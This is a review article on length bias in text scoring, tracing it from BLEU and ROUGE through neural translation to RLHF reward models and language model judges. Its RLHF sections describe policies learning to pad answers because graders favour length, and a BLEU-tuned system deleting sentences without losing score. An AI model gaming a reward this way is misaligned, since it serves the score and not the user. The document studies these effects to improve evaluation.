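# Length bias from BLEU and ROUGE to reward models and language model judges

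## What length bias is, and the terms needed to follow it

Length bias is the tendency of a text's score to rise or fall with its length when its quality stays the same. It matters most for machine-written text, because developers use scores to rank and train the systems that write it, and a system trained on a biased score picks up the bias. The problem goes back to the automatic translation scores of the early 2000s and persists in the models that grade and train chatbots now.

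*Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) presents a set of mathematics questions that already contain their own answers. In one, a sea monster eats a ship every hundred years, each ship carries twice as many people as the last, and the monster has eaten 847 people over three hundred years. The task is to say how many people it has eaten over those three hundred years. "The answer is 847" would be a complete answer. GPT-4 instead let X stand for the number of people on the first ship, wrote X + 2X + 4X = 847, solved for 121, 242 and 484, and added these back up to 847. Both answers are correct, but GPT-4's is more than a hundred words long.

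*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures padding by counting the characters in a reply beyond the "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, that answer is one word, "Canberra".

Chiang and Lee then asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT, both now several generations old, to choose between a short correct answer and a long answer full of needless calculation. When both answers were correct, the models favoured the long one. When the long answer was wrong, GPT-4 still chose it in 34% of cases, and ChatGPT consistently preferred it.

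Suppose a developer trains a system against a grader like that. The system writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Padded answers score higher, so the system learns to pad, though nobody asked it to. More of its answers are padded in the next round, and the cycle repeats.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

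The standard version of this loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to raise a score fitted to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect *preference pairs* and use them to train a *reward model*. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which answer a rater preferred. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that get high numbers. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

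A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the labels to the numbers. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the padded answer about the monster has a reward of 1.2 and the short one has a reward of 1.0. The chance that a rater prefers the padded answer is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55%. If the gap were 2, the chance would be 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Training works backwards from the collected labels, looking for the rewards that make them most probable under this formula. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so if they pick the padded one of two equally good answers 55 times in 100, a well-fitted reward model will score it 0.2 higher.

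Whether a gap of 0.2 is harmless depends on the *KL penalty*, a training term that lowers the policy's score as its probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) If β is the strength of the penalty, multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the exact form of the best possible policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula as its starting point.

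If raters prefer a padded answer to a short one 55 to 45, the reward gap between them is about 0.2. When the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy makes the padded answer exp(2), or about 7, times as likely as the short one. At β = 0.04, the value Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used for their standard RLHF runs in *A Long Way to Go*, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. Real training runs may stop well before they reach this optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a slight preference among raters can produce a policy that pads nearly every time.

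Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a *language model judge* instead, a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. They usually report the result as a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a system's answer to a fixed baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark of this kind with 805 instructions. A system exactly as good as the baseline should score 50%, but if the judge favours long answers, a wordy system can score higher without being any better.

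### Three reasons why length and score go together

Long answers often score higher, and often they should, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader wanted. Singhal and colleagues grant that length can be a legitimate thing to optimise for this reason. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language model judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was cut off, and the judges picked the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. A judge should prefer the longer answer in these pairs because the shorter one is missing content.

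Length and quality can also share a cause. In an exam, a student who knows the material might write four pages and get a proof right, while a weaker student writes one page and gets it wrong. Even if the examiner graded only the proofs, the marks would correlate with page count, but stretching the weaker student's answer to four pages would not correct the proof. Similarly, a more capable language model may write responses that are both longer and better.

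The remaining possibility, and the only one that counts as length bias, is that the scorer responds to length itself, as GPT-4 and ChatGPT seem to have done with the monster. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this bias as the average score given to texts of a given length minus their true quality. Across texts of the same true quality, an unbiased scorer gives the same average at every length. But nobody can observe true quality directly, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score comes from better content or only from a different length. This difficulty is called the *length confound*.

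A raw correlation between length and preference cannot show why raters prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a set of test dialogues in which the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. A scorer that only counted words would therefore agree with the raters 58% of the time. The raters may have preferred the longer answers because they said more, because better writers wrote them, or just because they were long.

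Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how much a raw comparison can mislead. They used the output of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, for which length should hardly matter, as a reward. They then resampled the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The raw gap in score between long and short reviews changed with the sample, although the classifier stayed the same. On several leading reward models, their own method gave much smaller effects of length than the raw comparison did, and they suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of such comparisons. That is a minority view, and their estimates also rest on assumptions, but their results are a good reason to distrust any claim of length bias based on a correlation alone.

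Collecting more preference pairs of the same kind does not help distinguish a feature that contributes to quality from one that merely accompanies it. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different reward functions fit the same labels equally well, however large the dataset. Telling the two kinds of feature apart takes either an experiment or an extra assumption.

### Three ways to test for length bias

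One approach is to compare only outputs of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket after RLHF. A gain within a bucket cannot come from a shift towards longer answers. However, the method needs buckets that contain answers from both systems, and on two of their three datasets the trained model's answers were so much longer than the original's that there was little overlap. They had to add a run with a stronger KL penalty. Matching on length also discards some real gains. If a system improves by including facts it used to leave out, the comparison understates its improvement.

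A second approach is to change the length and hold the content fixed. Soumik did this with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but, by design, no better, so the right verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. These same judges had nearly always picked the complete answer over the truncated one. Both experiments are needed to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness.

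The weak point is the rewriting, because a language model asked to change one attribute of a text also tends to fix typos and tidy the formatting, and the scorer may be responding to those changes. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. For example, they might shorten a long answer, lengthen the result, and compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that the incidental changes appear in both and cancel out. This works if the incidental changes are the same in both directions, which is a strong assumption for length because a model told to lengthen an answer may well add facts.

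There is also disagreement about what holding quality fixed means. Padding takes the reader's time and costs the operator money, as Borisov and colleagues stress, so one could say that a padded answer is worse and that a judge is right to mark it down. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this disagreement by using a weaker test. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, it uses a concise correct solution (171 words on average), a verbose correct one (477 words) and an incorrect one. A reward model passes if it prefers the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. The model can still favor one length in general, as long as verbosity does not make a wrong answer beat a right one.

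The third approach is statistical. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the difference in length and other factors, then recalculates the choice with that difference set to zero. Length-controlled win rates are calculated this way. The method needs no new answers, but it does need some existing comparisons in which the two answers are of similar length. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, and according to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the AlpacaEval benchmark does not check for it. If one system always writes three times as much as the other, the regression has to extrapolate to a case that is absent from the data. The analyst must also choose a shape for the relation between length and the judge's choice. Zhao and colleagues found that reward climbed steadily with length among short answers and levelled off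 among long ones, so a straight-line correction would be wrong for at least some answers.

### The direction depends on the scorer

Length bias can favour short text as well as long text, although most of the recent complaints are about long-winded chatbots. Soumik's figures suggest this, but a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of only six verdicts. Fein and colleagues found clearer evidence. An older reward model rewarded verbosity, while several newer ones penalised it after their developers had curated the training data to remove that preference.

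Translation offers the cleanest comparison, because different kinds of scorer rated the same pairs of texts. Zhang and colleagues generated a shorter and a longer version of each translation and kept only the 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had both judged equal in quality. MetricX-24, a model trained on human ratings of translations, preferred the shorter version in 56.4% of pairs translated out of English and 51.9% of pairs translated into it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, preferred the shorter version in 40.6% and 42.2%. On average, MetricX-24 favored shorter translations and Gemini favored longer ones, though both preferences were modest and MetricX-24's varied considerably by language.

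In the older scores, the direction of length bias follows from the arithmetic. These scores compare a system's output with a *reference*, a translation or summary written by a person. *Precision* is the share of the output that matches the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference that the output covers. If the reference has 20 words, an output of five words, all of them in the reference, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. An output of 60 words that includes all 20 has a precision of 33% and a recall of 100%. A score based only on precision therefore favors short outputs, and one based only on recall favors long ones. BLEU, a translation score, is based on precision, so it needs a brevity penalty that lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference.

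## BLEU: a translation score that favoured short output

Around 2000, developers changed their translation systems daily, but having people rate the output could take weeks or months. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", a program that could stand in for the raters. They assumed that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's. BLEU measures closeness by counting the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the output shares with one or more reference translations.

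### From matching words to the brevity penalty

Plain precision can give a useless translation a perfect score. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and a system writes "the" seven times, all seven words occur in the reference, so the precision is 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the counts, so that a word is matched no more often than it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this one, so the precision drops to 2/7. BLEU applies the same clipping to runs of two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of their product). The longer runs make the score depend on word order. For one Chinese sentence, a good translation matched 17 of its 18 words and a poor one matched 8 of 14. The gap was wider on two-word runs, where the good translation matched 10 of 17 and the poor one matched 1 of 13.

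Clipping stops a system from gaining precision by repeating words, but it doesn't penalise leaving words out. The three references for that Chinese sentence are 16, 18 and 16 words long. Suppose a system translates the whole sentence as "of the". Both words and the pair appear in a reference, so precision is 2/2 for single words and 1/1 for two-word runs. More generally, a system can raise its precision by leaving out the words it is least likely to get right.

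The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, but with several references, recall can score a bad translation above a good one. Papineni and colleagues give the references "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", which contain five different words. The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" covers all five, while "I always do", a perfect translation, covers only three. One could identify synonyms and count ideas instead of words, but this is complicated because the references also differ in length and word order.

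So they kept precision and multiplied it by a brevity penalty:

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

Here c is the total number of words in the system's output for the whole test set, and r is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each output sentence. If a system writes 90 words where the references have 100, the penalty is exp(1 − 100/90), or about 0.895, so the system loses about a tenth of its score. For "of the", with c = 2 and r = 16, the penalty is exp(−7), or about 0.0009.

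BLEU has no separate penalty for long output because extra words that match nothing already lower the precision. With a single 100-word reference, an output made of its first 90 words has perfect precision, but the brevity penalty reduces its score to 0.895. An output with all 100 words followed by ten that match nothing scores about 0.91 because its precision is lower, so the two mistakes lower the score by about the same amount. Without the brevity penalty, the cut-off output would score 1 and beat the complete one.

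Papineni and colleagues added up lengths over the corpus because calculating a penalty for each sentence and averaging the results would have penalised short sentences most. Leaving one word out of a five-word sentence multiplies the score by 0.78, while leaving one out of a twenty-word sentence multiplies it by 0.95. Adding up the lengths first lets a system be a word short in one sentence and a word long in another without being penalised.

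Papineni (2002) wrote in a short companion paper, *Machine Translation Evaluation*, that the penalty "acts like a cheating detector". He also reported that BLEU's correlation with human judgements was 0.99 for Chinese into English and 0.98 for Arabic into English. These tests mixed human and machine translations, though, and a high correlation is easier to reach when quality varies that much. They provide little evidence about whether BLEU can rank two versions of one system, which is what developers mostly used it for.

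### Long sentences that made room for short ones

BLEU's tolerance for long sentences in one place and short ones in another turned out to be a weakness. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008) describe three cases from their own work in which a system gained BLEU, or lost none, for reasons that had little to do with better translation. They point out that c/r resembles recall, but a sentence's recall cannot exceed 100%, whereas an output sentence can be 150% as long as its reference, and the surplus then makes up for a sentence that is too short.

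The clearest example is a Chinese-to-English system that they allowed to delete whole sentences. When they tuned it to maximize BLEU, it deleted 10.2% of the words in the tuning data and 8.6% of those in the test data. It translated each sentence independently, so it could not have moved the missing content elsewhere. Its test score was 39.1 (researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100), against 39.3 for the same system without deletion, and the difference was not statistically significant.

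Allowing the system to delete single words raised its BLEU score from 39.3 to 40.1. Some of that gain may reflect better translation, because Chinese has particles with no English counterpart. But the system also dropped words it could translate. One reference reads "urban construction becomes new hotspot for foreign investment in qinghai", and the version with deletion left out the urban construction. METEOR, another score that gives more weight to recall, fell from 59.2 to 57.9.

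In another case, Chiang and colleagues tuned one system on Arabic news reports, one on Arabic weblogs and a third on a mixture. Each specialised system scored higher than the mixed one on its own genre, by 3.2 BLEU points on news and 0.5 on weblogs, but the mixed system scored higher on the two genres combined, 31.5 to 30.4. It wrote about 1.35 English words per Arabic word in both genres, which made its news translations 14% longer than the references and its weblog translations 13% shorter. News was easier to translate, so the extra words were more likely to match the references there, and they made up for most of the weblogs' shortfall in the total length.

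BLEU's penalty for short output can also make a significance test contradict itself. Two versions of one system scored 29.6 and 29.3. The first version's output was slightly longer than the references, and the second's was slightly shorter. A common significance test swaps sentences from one version into the other, one at a time, and records whether BLEU rises. By this test, each version was significantly better than the other, because swapping shorter sentences into the long version incurred no penalty, while swapping longer sentences into the short version reduced its penalty.

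Chiang and colleagues proposed a small fix that counts each output sentence as no longer than its reference when adding up the lengths, much as BLEU already clips word counts. Suppose two references have 20 words each and a system writes 30 words for one and 10 for the other. Under the original rule, the output total is 40 words, which matches the reference total, so there is no penalty. With the cap, the output total is 20 + 10 = 30 words, and the penalty is exp(1 − 40/30), or about 0.72.

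The sentence-deleting system had been level with its rival, but it fell 2.4 points behind under the strict penalty. After being retuned on the strict score, it all but stopped deleting sentences, and the share of single words it deleted in the test data fell from 7.7% to 5.0%. The specialised systems also moved ahead on the combined test set, though only by 0.2 points. Average correlation with human judgements rose from 67.1% to 71.9% on data from a 2007 translation workshop.

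That last figure deserves some caution, because a high correlation with human judgement is no evidence that a score handles length properly if all the systems write about the same amount. Chiang and colleagues had also designed a new score with an adjustable penalty for inserted words. It agreed better with the human judges when they made the penalty negative, so that every spurious word raised the score. They put this down to having too few systems in the sample, and suggested that such datasets should include some straw-man systems with very short or very long output.

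The way BLEU chooses r can also favour shorter output. Suppose a sentence has references of 12 and 17 words. An output of 16 words is closest in length to the longer reference and gets a small penalty. If the system cuts two words, the output is closer to the shorter reference and the penalty disappears. The version of BLEU that the US standards institute NIST used at the time always took the shortest reference, so it penalised short output even less. According to *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel, 2015), NIST's scoring tool had gone back to the closest reference by 2015.

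### Tuning on BLEU changed how much systems wrote

Chiang and colleagues had tuned on BLEU over a whole corpus. Different problems appeared when developers began tuning on one sentence at a time. The statistical translation systems of that period ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of component scores, such as scores for word correspondence and for the fluency of the English. Tuning meant finding weights that put the candidates with high BLEU on top. The standard method could handle only a handful of weights. *Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) introduced pairwise ranking optimisation, which could handle thousands. It takes two candidate translations of the same sentence and adjusts the weights so that the one with the higher BLEU ranks higher. Reward models later learned from pairs of answers in much the same way.

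Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, investigated why systems tuned this way produced translations that were too short. On three Arabic-to-English set-ups, the output was 98.1%, 95.8% and 95.2% of the reference length, even on the data used for tuning.

Much of the trouble came from a change to BLEU. The method needs a score for each sentence, but a single sentence often has no matching four-word run. One of the four precisions is then zero, and so is their product. To avoid this, the method adds one to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams, so that m matches out of h become (m + 1)/(h + 1). This raises the precision but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. Nakov and colleagues explain that this is inconsistent, because an extra match implies an extra word in the reference, yet the penalty still uses the old reference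 length. A ten-word output for a ten-word reference gets no penalty, although the precision formula assumes an eleven-word reference. If the penalty allowed for the extra word, it would be exp(1 − 11/10), or about 0.90.

Adding one to the counts also raises precision more for short outputs, because their counts are small. A four-word output that matches nothing has a smoothed precision of 0.30, and a ten-word one has 0.11.

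Scoring sentences one by one adds to the problem. If a slightly short sentence is penalised slightly less than a slightly long one, each sentence ends up a little short, and the score does not reflect the resulting drop in the length of the whole corpus. Scoring the whole corpus at once, which Chiang and colleagues had found open to abuse, therefore also did some good, because it constrained the total length.

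Nakov and colleagues tried several fixes. One adds a word to the reference length in the penalty, to match the smoothed precision. Another, which they call grounding, subtracts the precision a sentence would get with no matches. They also tried removing the ceiling of 1 on the penalty, which turns it into a bonus for long output, and replacing the sentence score with BLEU over a running corpus. Each cell in the table gives the output length on the tuning data as a share of the reference length, followed by the change in BLEU on the test data. The news set has four references per sentence and the talks have one.

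| Score used for tuning | News | Talks | Talks, tuning and test sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed sentence BLEU | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Penalty smoothed as well | 0.988, +0.20 | 0.987, +0.04 | 0.991, +0.65 |
| Penalty smoothed, precision grounded | 0.992, +0.34 | 0.996, −0.01 | 1.003, +0.62 |
| No ceiling on the penalty | 0.992, +0.36 | 1.024, −0.71 | 1.033, −0.05 |
| Corpus BLEU | 1.000, +0.14 | 1.000, −0.14 | 1.000, +0.29 |

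Smoothing the penalty helped on every set, though only barely on one. Removing the ceiling worked on the news but made the output too long on the talks. Corpus BLEU gave exactly the right length on all three tuning sets. To check whether the score or the tuning method caused the short output, Nakov and colleagues also used the smoothed sentence score with a different tuner, one that normally gets the length right. Its output was also too short, though less so, which suggests that pairwise ranking adds some bias of its own. The gains are modest, and because they are measured in BLEU, which penalises short output by design, they don't show that a reader would have liked the translations better.

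A year later the same group reported the opposite problem in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2013). They tuned on the longer half of the data, expecting this to ease the length bias because smoothing matters less for long sentences, but the test score fell by about three points. In the first round, the better candidate in each pair happened to be slightly longer on average (45.2 words against 44.6), so the tuner shifted the weights too far towards longer output. By the third round, the worse candidates averaged 261 words, against about 53 for the references, and were mostly gibberish.

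The method could not recover from this because it selects the pairs with the largest difference in BLEU, and the largest difference is between a decent translation and 261 words of gibberish. It also keeps candidates from earlier rounds, so the gibberish accumulates. The previous year's repairs to the smoothing recovered only about one point. Rejecting pairs whose lengths differed by more than a small limit solved the problem and raised the score from 44.7 to about 48. Nakov and colleagues treat this as a fault of the pairwise method, separate from the length bias, because two other tuners handled the same long sentences well.

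Even with that fault repaired, output length depended on the tuning data. Guzmán and colleagues tuned systems on the short, middle and long sentences of several datasets. With pairwise ranking, short tuning sentences led to output slightly shorter than the references, and long ones led to output that was increasingly too long. With the older method, which tunes on corpus BLEU, the wordiness of the output closely followed that of the tuning set. The correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.44 for pairwise ranking.

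Researchers have recently returned to BLEU as a training target, this time for chatbots. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored pairs of chatbot answers against references written by other language models. With five references, BLEU agreed with human preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a small reward model and 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. Neither BLEU's precision nor its brevity penalty predicted human preferences well alone. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with BLEU as the reward. It averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 45.9 when trained with the reward model.

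However, the references have to be about the right length. Agreement was 69.5% with a single reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and over 72% with one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose references were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams obscure the useful signal. The brevity penalty may also contribute. When the reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, the penalty multiplies the score by about 0.03. Making the answer 10% longer raises that factor to about 0.045, a 50% increase, so BLEU can favour longer output if its references are long enough.

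### Neural translation and the habit of stopping early

Neural networks replaced statistical systems in the second half of the 2010s, and they had a bias towards short output that did not come from BLEU. A neural translation model writes one word at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next word and to a stop symbol that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these probabilities, so it shrinks as the translation grows. Suppose the right translation has 20 words and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.6. Their product is about 1 in 27,000. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to stopping before the first word, an empty translation is more probable than the right one.

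In practice, systems seldom find that empty translation. They use beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations in parallel and drops the rest at each step. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) gives an example in which ending the translation immediately ranked 622nd among the options for the first step, so a search that keeps 10 candidates discards it there. Widening the search made translations shorter, although a wider search should find better ones. With 10 candidates, a Russian-to-English system scored 24.9 BLEU, and its output was 90% as long as the reference. With 1,000, it scored 3.7, its output was 31% as long as the reference, and 37.3% of its translations were empty.

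The common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sum of the log probabilities by the number of words. In the example above, the 20-word translation has a total of 20 × log 0.6, or −10.2, which is lower than the empty translation's −9.2. Dividing by length raises its score to −0.51, well above the empty translation, which stays at −9.2 because its stop symbol counts as one word. Google's production system divided by ((5 + m)/6)^α instead, where m is the number of words and α sets the strength of the correction. Another option is to add a fixed reward γ for each word.

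Both simple corrections worked. With 1,000 candidates, length normalisation brought the Russian system back to 25.3 BLEU and the word reward brought it to 25.7, each with output about 2% longer than the references. Unlike length normalisation, the word reward has a setting to adjust, and its best value varied a good deal. With 10 candidates, it was 1.20 for French into English and 0.35 for English into French, with the same data and the same kind of network. Murray and Chiang recommend tuning it for every model, which took them from a few minutes to several hours.

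BLEU's bias makes it harder to tell whether length normalisation or a word reward is the better correction. On French into English with 10 candidates, length normalisation scored 1.3 BLEU points higher than the word reward, but the two had the same METEOR score. The normalised output was 3% shorter than the references and the rewarded output was 3% longer. Murray and Chiang attribute the BLEU difference to the metric's slight bias toward short text.

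Some researchers regard overly short translations as a fault in the model that beam search hides. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, confirmed this by building a search that is certain to find the most probable translation. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty. This happened more often with longer sentences, and with nearly all of those above 40 tokens. Forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the source didn't help much, because many of the most probable translations were then only just above the limit.

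Length normalisation also corrected the output length in these tests, but the translation the model rated most probable was still not the best one. On the part of the test set where exact search was feasible, normalisation raised its BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4, with output 3% longer than the references. An ordinary search with ten candidates and no length correction scored slightly higher, at 37.0.

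Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model can rate an empty output above every good one. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and some of the training examples are noise, spread evenly over 10 bad outputs. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as less than a third of the examples are noise. But a scientific abstract might have 2^100 equally good versions, so each has a tiny probability. A noise rate of one in a trillion is then enough to make a bad output the most probable. An empty output is a typical example because there is only one way to produce it, so its probability isn't split among many versions.

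Their measurements on larger models fit this account. For LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts, mostly open-ended questions with many possible answers. Users rarely notice because chatbots usually pick words at random according to their probabilities instead of searching for the single most probable text, so an output with a probability of one in a trillion almost never appears.

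Developers have since applied length normalisation to translation scores too. Many newer scores need no reference translation and use a trained model to predict how many errors a translation contains. Zhang and colleagues joined up to five consecutive, correctly translated passages and scored the text after each addition. All six scores they tested fell as the text grew, in all ten languages, and MetricX-24 lost between 4 and 8 points out of 100. They traced MetricX-24's drop to its training data, in which long texts without errors are rare, so the model had learned to treat length as a sign of errors. When they retrained it to predict errors per unit of length, the drop shrank for texts of more than three passages, and the model's accuracy on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original's.

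## ROUGE: a summary score that favoured long output

ROUGE scores summaries much as BLEU scores translations, but it began as a measure of recall. Chin-Yew Lin published it in 2004, and the name is short for "recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation". Recall suits summaries because the main worry is that a summary leaves out something important, but a system can raise its recall by writing more. BLEU has a brevity penalty for short output, but ROUGE had no equivalent penalty for long output, so the people running an evaluation had to limit the length themselves, which they did for about ten years.

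### Why extra words never lower recall

The basic version, ROUGE-N, counts how many of the reference's n-grams also occur in the system's summary:

ROUGE-N recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE clips the matches as BLEU does. With several references, the formula adds up both counts over all of them.

Suppose the reference is "flood closes main bridge in Leeds". The summary "flood closes bridge" matches three of the six words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.50. Another system writes "flood closes bridge in Leeds on Monday after a week of heavy rain" and gets 5/6, or 0.83. Its last eight words match nothing and cost nothing. The denominator contains only the reference's words, so nothing the system writes can change it, and words added at the end can't undo a match that is already there. (A word inserted in the middle can break up a matching pair, so for longer n-grams this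 holds only for words added at the end.)

No summary that picks words out of an article can have a higher ROUGE-1 recall than the article itself, so a system could score very well by returning the whole article.

### Fixed lengths kept the bias in check

The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), summarization evaluations that NIST ran in the 2000s, avoided this by limiting the length. In 2004, when ROUGE was the only score for four of the five tasks, NIST cut off every summary at a set length before scoring it. The limit was 75 bytes (roughly, characters) for a very short summary of one article and 665 bytes for a summary of about ten articles on the same topic. A shorter summary earned no bonus. NIST's *DUC 2004* explains that the rule modelled an application with a fixed space for the summary, where text beyond the limit is useless and empty space is wasted. NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents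 for Summarization, and Measures* keeps the same rule, with a limit of 250 words.

If every summary has c words and the reference has r, a summary with M matches has a recall of M/r and a precision of M/c. Both denominators are constant, so recall and precision rank the systems in the same order. A system can add a word only by removing another.

The limit worked only if everyone applied it the same way. Hong, Conroy and colleagues (2014), in *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, found three different ROUGE-1 recall figures in the literature for the best official entry of 2004: 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%. The figures depended on settings such as where to cut the summary and whether to count function words. Even under the 665-byte limit, a system could fit in more words by using shorter ones. When Hong and colleagues cut the output of twelve systems at 100 words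 and scored it with identical settings, the best and worst differed by only 4.5 points, compared with the 8.3-point spread in the figures published for the single 2004 entry.

### Neural summarizers dropped the limit

According to Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, the most cited summarization papers from 2000 to 2015 all compared systems at equal length. Neural summarizers changed this because, like neural translation models, they generate a stop symbol that determines the length of their output. Scoring still followed the old rule at first. Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020) note in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* that an influential 2015 headline generator had its output cut at 75 characters, while its successor a year later was scored without the cut, using F1, the harmonic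 mean of precision and recall.

Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) explained the switch to F1 in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*. Length limits varied between datasets, which made results hard to compare, and recall without a limit unfairly favoured long summaries. They wrote that F1, which doesn't impose a limit, "solves this problem since it can penalize longer summaries". Sun and colleagues note that the rest of the field adopted F1 without further discussion.

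The old limit did have awkward effects. To compete on the DUC data, Nallapati and colleagues had to stop their model from ending a summary and force it to write exactly 30 words every time. F1 also looked safe on their own headline data, because their models averaged 7.8 to 8.3 words without any tuning, close to the average of about 8.7 in the references.

But the same paper introduced a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles whose reference summaries average 53 words over several sentences. The dataset became the standard test for neural summarizers, and summary lengths varied much more on it.

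### When F1 rewards extra words

With M matching words, an output of c words and a reference of r words, precision is M/c and recall is M/r. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2M / (c + r)

Suppose the system adds k words, of which m match. The new score is 2(M + m)/(c + k + r). Comparing the two fractions shows that the score has gone up exactly when

m/k > M/(c + r)

The left side is the precision of the added words, and the right side is half the current F1. So adding words lowers F1 only if their precision is less than half the summary's current F1.

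A ten-word summary with five words that match a ten-word reference has an F1 of 10/20, or 0.50. Adding words raises the score if more than a quarter of them match. If the system adds five words and two match, F1 rises to 14/25, or 0.56, even though only 40% of the new words match, compared with 50% of the original ones. If it instead adds 20 words and three match, F1 drops to 16/40, or 0.40.

The better summarizers of the late 2010s had a ROUGE-1 F1 of about 0.40 on the CNN/Daily Mail data, so an extra word raised the expected score if it had more than a one in five chance of matching. That threshold is low in practice, and words like "the", "of" and "in" count as matches too. Clipping eventually stops the gains, because once every "the" in the reference has been matched, another "the" in the summary doesn't count as a match.

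A weaker system needs even fewer matches for extra words to raise its score. At an F1 of 0.25, one match in eight is enough, so the systems with the worst content selection can gain most from writing more. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a general version of this rule for programs that assign labels. If a program's probabilities are accurate, it gets the best F1 by accepting every label whose probability is above half of the best achievable F1. A program with no information about which labels are correct should accept all of them.

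### How much length was worth in published results

Sun and colleagues measured the effect on the CNN/Daily Mail test set by varying the output length of four summarizers. The first copied the opening sentences of the article, the second picked sentences at random, the third (TextRank) picked the sentences most central to the article, and the fourth was the pointer-generator, a neural model that can copy words from the source. Output ranged from 50 to 300 words for the first three and from 50 to about 150 for the pointer-generator. For all four, recall kept rising with length and precision kept falling, while F1 rose steeply and then declined slowly. Above 100 words, longer output did not raise any system's F1, so F1 does penalise length there, as Nallapati and colleagues had expected.

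However, the systems in the literature weren't in that range. Sun and colleagues re-scored 16 systems and baselines whose average summary lengths ranged from 43 to 85 words, where F1 was still rising with length. Random sentences scored 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85, so length alone added over five points on the usual scale of 100. The plain pointer-generator and the best system in the comparison were also five points apart.

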